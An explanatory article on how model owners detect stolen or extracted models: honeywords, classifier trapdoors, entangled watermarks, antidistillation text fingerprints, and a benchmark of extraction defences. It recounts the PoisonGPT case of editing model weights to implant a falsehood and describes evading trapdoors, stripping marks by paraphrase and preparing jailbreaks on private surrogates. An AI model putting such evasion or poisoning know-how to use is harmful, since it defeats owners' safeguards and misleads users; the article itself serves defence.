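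In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported LameHug, malware used in an attack on Ukrainian government bodies. The malware used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model with published weights, to turn written descriptions into commands for the infected computer. It sent its requests through Hugging Face's online interface rather than running the model locally, so Hugging Face could log them, but Alibaba, which had developed and released the model, could not.

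In MITRE's PoisonGPT case study, researchers downloaded the open model GPT-J-6B, edited its weights so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, and uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name one letter short of the original's. Hugging Face disabled the model after the researchers disclosed the exercise. The altered model's accuracy on a standard test differed from the original's by only 0.1%, so the test scores would not have exposed it, but a search for names almost identical to that of a well-known publisher could have.

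## Marks planted in a model so that copies can be recognised

An owner who can't observe offline work can still, before any theft, plant something in the material that will later expose the thief. Password files are the simplest case.

*Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) proposes storing 20 hashed passwords for each user instead of one. Nineteen are plausible decoys, called honeywords. A thief who cracks all 20 hashes cannot tell from the file which password the user chose.

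A separate, well-protected computer, the honeychecker, stores only the position of each user's real password in the list. When someone logs in with a password that matches one of the 20 hashes, the login server sends that hash's position to the honeychecker, which raises an alarm if the position is wrong. The site can then lock the account, or let the intruder into a fake system and watch what they do. A thief who steals only the honeychecker's records gets the positions but no passwords.

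If the decoys are perfectly convincing, the thief's first login has a 95% chance of setting off the alarm. Real decoys may be less convincing, since a random string looks out of place beside a pet's name and a birth year. But even poor decoys work against a thief who uses many accounts. If each login has a 25% chance of hitting a decoy, ten logins to different accounts have a 94% chance of hitting at least one.

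False alarms should be rare, because users don't know their decoys and could only type one by accident. An alarm therefore means that somebody has probably read the file and cracked part of it, but it doesn't reveal who did it or when. A thief who doesn't try to log in won't trigger an alarm.

### Trapdoors in image classifiers

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, built a counterpart for image classifiers. An attacker with a copy of a classifier can use its internal calculations to search for a small change that produces a chosen wrong label. Shan and colleagues plant an easy solution for this search to find, which they call a trapdoor:

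1. The owner chooses a label to protect and a faint pattern Δ, such as a few small squares of noise blended into the picture at 10% strength.
2. The owner trains the classifier to label ordinary pictures correctly, but to give the protected label to any picture containing the pattern.
3. The owner runs many patterned pictures through the classifier and averages the activations, the internal numbers it computes just before choosing a label. This average is the trapdoor's signature.
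4. The live system compares each new picture's activations with the signature for the label it received, and raises an alarm if they are too similar.

If ℓ measures the classifier's error, F is the classifier, y the correct label and y_t the protected one, the training in step 2 minimises

ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ · ℓ(y_t, F(x + Δ)),

where λ sets how much weight the trapdoor gets. Anyone who copies the classifier also copies the trapdoor, while the detector stays with the owner.

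Shan and colleagues tested trapdoors on handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and the faces of 1,283 people. With a trapdoor for every label, the detector caught at least 94% of the attacks from each of six standard methods, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The trapdoors lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about 1% at most. But the false-alarm rate is a serious problem, because a service with 10 million requests a day would get 500,000 false alarms.

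Trapdoors also passed into surrogates. When an attacker trained a surrogate on the answers of a protected traffic-sign classifier, the detector caught more than 95% of the attacks prepared on the surrogate. An attacker who knew the exact pattern could train the trapdoor out of a stolen copy, and the detector then missed most of the attacks prepared on that copy. But at most 6.7% of those attacks worked on the live model, apparently because the trapdoor had changed the classifier so much. The attacker would therefore need many attempts on the live system.

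Attacks designed to avoid the trapdoors were much more successful. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, reduced the detection rate of the basic version to zero. Shan and colleagues then added random choices to the detector and more trapdoors to the model. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) reported getting past the defence again, and the defence's designers confirmed the result.

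A trapdoor has to be in the weights to attract the attacker's search, so an attacker with the weights can work out roughly where it is and avoid it. Honeywords don't have this weakness, because the position of the real password is stored on another computer. A trapdoor may still catch attackers who don't know about it. These tests all used classifiers with a fixed list of labels, so they are weak evidence of whether a similar trap would work against jailbreaks.

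### Why early watermarks disappeared in extraction

Trapdoors are meant to expose attacks on the live system, and other marks to help an owner recognise a model built from a copy. The usual early method was to train a classifier to give surprising answers to a few secret inputs. If a suspect model gave the same answers, it was probably a copy.

This worked for exact copies but often failed for surrogates, for a reason that Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, illustrate with a tiny classifier. It takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and should answer 1 if their sum is more than 1. The owner also trains it to answer 1 whenever x₂ is −1, which never happens in ordinary use. An attacker then extracts it using ordinary inputs. The resulting surrogate answers 1 when

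0.96 · max(0, x₁) + 1.08 · max(0, x₂) > 1,

which is nearly the right rule. But when x₂ is −1, the left side can't exceed 0.96, so the surrogate always answers 0. The attacker has removed the mark without knowing that it existed.

Jia and colleagues found that larger networks also use mostly different neurons for marked and ordinary inputs. Their entangled watermarks add a training objective that encourages the network to represent both kinds of input in the same way, so someone who copies the ordinary behaviour also copies part of the mark. On average, surrogates gave the owner's chosen answer to more than 38% of the marked inputs, compared with less than 10% for the earlier method. Accuracy fell by less than 0.81 percentage points on average.

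The owner could claim ownership of a surrogate with 95% confidence after fewer than 100 queries. That is a low standard for an accusation, since one in 20 unrelated models would also test positive. The experiments used image and speech classifiers. For language models, researchers have mostly put the mark in the text the model writes.

### How antidistillation fingerprinting marks text

*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) builds on a text watermark published in 2023. Before the model writes each token, a hash function uses a secret key and the previous two tokens to label half of the vocabulary green and the other half red. The lists change at almost every step and look random to anyone without the key. The older watermark gives every green token the same boost, so more than half of the tokens in marked text are green. Researchers later found that a model trained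 on such text picks up a weaker preference for green tokens.

Boosting every green token equally makes the text worse, including in places where a surrogate learns little from the change. Xu and colleagues instead try to change the tokens that will affect the surrogate most. The owner doesn't know what the surrogate looks like, so uses a small model of their own as a stand-in. Let q be the probability that the stand-in gives to a token, and L the total probability it gives to all green tokens. The adjustment is

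Δ = q(1 − L) for a green token, and Δ = −qL for a red one.

The owner multiplies Δ by a strength λ, adds the result to the logarithm of the live model's probability for that token, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. The table shows an invented example with four possible words and λ = 4, in which the live model and the stand-in start with the same probabilities.

| Next word | List | Probability before | Δ | Probability after |
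|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | green | 50% | 0.220 | 82% |
| then | red | 40% | −0.224 | 11% |
| thus | green | 6% | 0.026 | 5% |
| hence | red | 4% | −0.022 | 2% |

The change mostly affects the two likely words. If the stand-in is 99.9% sure of the next token, every Δ is below 0.001 in size and the text hardly changes. This helps protect passages where only one token is right, such as the digits of a sum.

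The formula estimates how much the stand-in's green probability would rise if it trained on the token. Calculating this properly would mean comparing, for every token in the vocabulary, how the token and the green total each depend on all of the stand-in's weights. Xu and colleagues avoid this by assuming that training can change each token's score independently and equally easily. This assumption holds exactly only if training changes just the last layer, but it reduces the calculation to one extra run of the stand-in per token.

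The surrogate never receives the key, but it learns from many answers that certain words are slightly more common after certain pairs of tokens. Those words are green more often than chance would explain.

### Testing a suspect model

To test a suspect model, the owner has it add one token to each of many texts, each ending in a different pair of tokens. A model that has never learned from marked text, even indirectly, should choose green tokens about half the time. If the suspect model's weights are public, the owner can read the probability of a green token directly and needs fewer texts for the same certainty.

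Suppose that 540 out of 1,000 tokens are green, where 500 are expected. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 15.8, so

z = (540 − 500) / 15.8 ≈ 2.5.

An unrelated model would score this high or higher with a probability of about 0.006, which is the one-sided p-value. Xu and colleagues use a more cautious formula, in which n is the number of tokens and g is the green share:

p = exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²).

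For this example, the cautious formula gives exp(−3.2), or about 0.04, without relying on a bell-curve approximation. An owner who wants stronger evidence can test more tokens. If the green share is still 54% after 4,000 tokens, the formula gives a p of about 0.000003.

The chance that a suspect model is innocent depends on both the p-value and the base rate, which is the share of tested models that trained on marked answers. A p-value of 0.006 therefore doesn't mean that this chance is 0.6%.

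An owner who tests more models needs a stricter threshold. Testing 200 unrelated models at a threshold of 0.006 gives about a 70% chance of at least one false accusation. To keep that chance at 1% or less, the owner can divide 1% by the number of models and use the result as the threshold for each.

| Models tested | Threshold for each | Green tokens needed in 1,000 | By the cautious formula |
|---|---|---|---|
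| 1 | 0.01 | 537 | 548 |
| 200 | 0.00005 | 562 | 571 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000001 | 589 | 596 |

A score of 540 is therefore some evidence against a single suspect, but not against one picked from 200 for its high score. Retesting the same model, for example with new prompts or another key, also adds to the number of tests to account for.

The owner must also have fixed the key in advance. Someone who tries 1,000 keys on an innocent model will typically find one that gives a p-value of around 0.001. Anyone judging such a claim should ask for proof that the key is older than the suspect model. An owner could prove this by giving a hash of the key to a third party before using it.

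### The cost of a clear fingerprint

Xu and colleagues marked the answers of a 7-billion-parameter model and trained 3-billion-parameter surrogates on them. They tested the surrogates without using the exact answers they were trained on, since an owner usually won't know which answers an attacker kept. In a school mathematics comparison where the live model was equally accurate under both methods, the fingerprint gave a p-value of 0.01 and the older watermark gave 0.09. The fingerprint also did better on dialogue and programming, including when the surrogate came from a different model family than the stand-in.

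A stronger fingerprint makes the live model's answers worse. In one experiment with strong marking, the live model solved 52% of the mathematics problems with the fingerprint and 47% with the older watermark. An attacker may also be able to see strong marking. Xu and colleagues developed their fingerprint from antidistillation sampling, which Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, found often makes reasoning ungrammatical. The fingerprint may be less noticeable, because antidistillation sampling is designed to harm the surrogate rather than mark it. Xu and colleagues report that text with their fingerprint is more coherent and less repetitive than text with the older watermark at a similar fingerprint strength.

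Because of this drawback, they expect owners to mark answers only when they suspect extraction. But the fingerprint then depends on query monitoring, and an extraction campaign that the monitoring misses gets unmarked answers.

If the owner notices a campaign halfway through and only then starts marking answers, the attacker gets a mixture of marked and clean ones. Xu and colleagues found that the signal fades as the marked share falls. If it fades in proportion, a surrogate that would choose green tokens 54% of the time after training only on marked answers would choose them 50.8% of the time if a fifth of the answers were marked. The owner would then need 25,000 tokens instead of 1,000 to reach the same z. An attacker who also trains on answers from other companies' models dilutes the mark in the same way.

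### Which marks survived in the benchmark

Liu and colleagues included this fingerprint in their October 2026 benchmark of ten defences against extraction. Two of the other nine also plant marks in answers. Radioactivity uses the older green-list watermark, and GINSEW varies word probabilities in a regular wave and later checks the surrogate for the same frequency.

The live model in these tests had 72 billion parameters and the surrogates had 7 billion. Each surrogate was trained on the live model's answers to 1,000 queries, using one of three methods. SeqKD trains the surrogate directly on answers to a fixed set of questions. SODA trains the surrogate to prefer the live model's answers to its own. QEDKS starts with three questions and generates the rest from templates and follow-ups.

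For every combination, Liu and colleagues trained one surrogate on clean answers and another on marked ones. A mark that works should give weak evidence for the clean surrogate and strong evidence for the marked one. Each cell below lists the clean surrogate's result first.

| Mark | SeqKD | SODA | QEDKS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation fingerprinting (p-value) | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0.92 / 0.88 |
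| Radioactivity (p-value) | 0.36 / 0.32 | 0.03 / 0.18 | 0.00000003 / 0.00000003 |
| GINSEW (signal strength, × 10⁻²⁰) | 1.4 / 2.0 | 2.8 / 0.8 | 0.06 / 1.5 |

None of the marks survived in a form that an owner could rely on. Antidistillation fingerprinting gave no useful evidence against any surrogate. With GINSEW, no threshold could flag the marked QEDKS surrogate without also flagging a clean model. The marked surrogate's signal was more than 20 times as strong as the clean QEDKS surrogate's, but it was only about as strong as the clean SeqKD surrogate's and weaker than the clean SODA surrogate's.

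The worst result is Radioactivity's false positive on the clean QEDKS surrogate. Its p-value of about 0.00000003 is below the stricter threshold for 200 suspects, and even the one for 300,000. Such a small value almost certainly means that the test's assumptions don't hold for this surrogate. One possible cause is that template questions produce repetitive text, and the test counts the repetitions as independent evidence. An owner should therefore run any such test on many models known to be clean, including some trained on narrow or repetitive data.

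The failure to detect marked surrogates is weaker evidence against the marks themselves, because some of the surrogates had received very little training. With 1,000 answers in groups of 32, SeqKD updates the surrogate only about 31 times. Xu and colleagues used 7,473 mathematics problems and trained more weights. A campaign with millions of queries might pass on a much clearer mark, but the benchmark tested marks with at most 1,000 queries.

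The marks changed the surrogates' average accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.7 percentage points, so they neither protected the live model's abilities nor gave the attacker much reason to avoid marked answers. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how much the marks worsened the live model's own answers, which is the effect customers would notice.

Three other defences in the benchmark alter answers to make them less useful for training. The largest effect was on QEDKS surrogates, whose accuracy fell from 63.3% to 59.8%. In the other eight combinations, accuracy changed by about one percentage point or less, and it rose in two of them.

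An attacker can also rewrite the answers before training on them. Liu and colleagues tried paraphrasing the answers with another model, and translating them into French and back. They used a different pair of models for this test, and again none of the marks was clearly detectable even without rewriting, so the test can't show how well rewriting removes a mark. Paraphrasing lowered the surrogate's accuracy by 0.1 to 3.6 points, and translation lowered it by 5 to 11. A better rewriting model would probably lower accuracy less.

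### Tests that need no planted mark

An owner who never planted a mark can still look for similarities between the suspect model and their own. People recognised the leaked "miqu" model this way, though the matter was settled only when Mistral confirmed it.

DuFFin, the tenth defence in the benchmark, measures this kind of resemblance by giving the live model and the suspect the same multiple-choice questions and counting how often they choose the same answer. Liu and colleagues gave 508 questions to three surrogates and to four models not extracted from the live model.

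| Model | Agreement with the live model |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (not extracted) | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct (not extracted) | 54.7% |
| QEDKS surrogate | 46.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (not extracted) | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (not extracted) | 27.8% |
| SODA surrogate | 25.4% |
| SeqKD surrogate | 25.2% |

An owner who accused the model with the highest score would be wrong. Of the 12 possible pairs of a surrogate and a model that wasn't extracted, the surrogate scored higher in only 2 (17%), where guessing would give 50%.

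Part of the problem is the choice of comparison models. The two highest-scoring models came from the same developer as the live model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and may have had similar training. But the test would still do badly without them, as only two of the remaining six pairs were in the right order.

How often two models agree also depends on how accurate they are. Two unrelated models that each answer 80% of questions correctly will agree on at least 64% of them, if their mistakes are independent. Shared mistakes would be better evidence of copying, though models can learn the same mistake from the same public source.

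Another approach is to check whether the suspect model can reproduce specific answers that the live model once gave. Xu and colleagues warn against relying on this, citing research in which models fail to repeat text they were trained on, or complete verbatim some text they were never trained on. Methods for detecting whether a particular text was in a language model's main training data have often done little better than chance.

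### What a positive result proves

A reliable positive result from a fingerprint in the answers shows that the suspect model was trained on marked text. It doesn't show who collected that text or whether they broke any rules. The suspect model's developer may have had permission to distil the live model, bought old conversations, or downloaded answers that a customer had posted online. The text may not have come directly from the live model, because a surrogate trained on marked text can produce text that passes a weaker form of the mark to a third model.

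An owner could use a different key for each group of suspected accounts, so that a match would show which group's answers had ended up in the suspect model's training data. But the owner would have to test every key, with a stricter threshold to allow for the extra tests, and each key would mark fewer answers. The account holders might also have sold the answers to somebody else, so the owner would still need account and payment records to connect the suspect model's developer with the queries.

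Someone may also have planted the mark in an innocent developer's model. A rival who has trained a model on marked answers can use it to generate more marked text and publish that text where other developers will collect it. Liu and colleagues point to recent research on forged marks and false claims of ownership, and warn that a defence can appear effective for the wrong reason if nobody measures how often it wrongly identifies innocent models as copies.

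The absence of the mark proves even less, because antidistillation fingerprinting is part of how the live system chooses tokens and is not in the weights. Someone who steals the model file and runs it with ordinary software gets unmarked text. To recognise an exact copy, the owner needs either a mark trained into the weights or access to the suspect's weights to compare the two files.

All these tests of origin also require access to the suspect model, or at least to a large amount of its text. A single fraudulent email isn't enough. If a surrogate chooses green tokens 54% of the time, a 300-token email will contain about 162 of them instead of the 150 expected by chance, which gives a p-value of about 0.08. If an attacker keeps the surrogate private, prepares a jailbreak on it and then deletes it, there is nothing to test.
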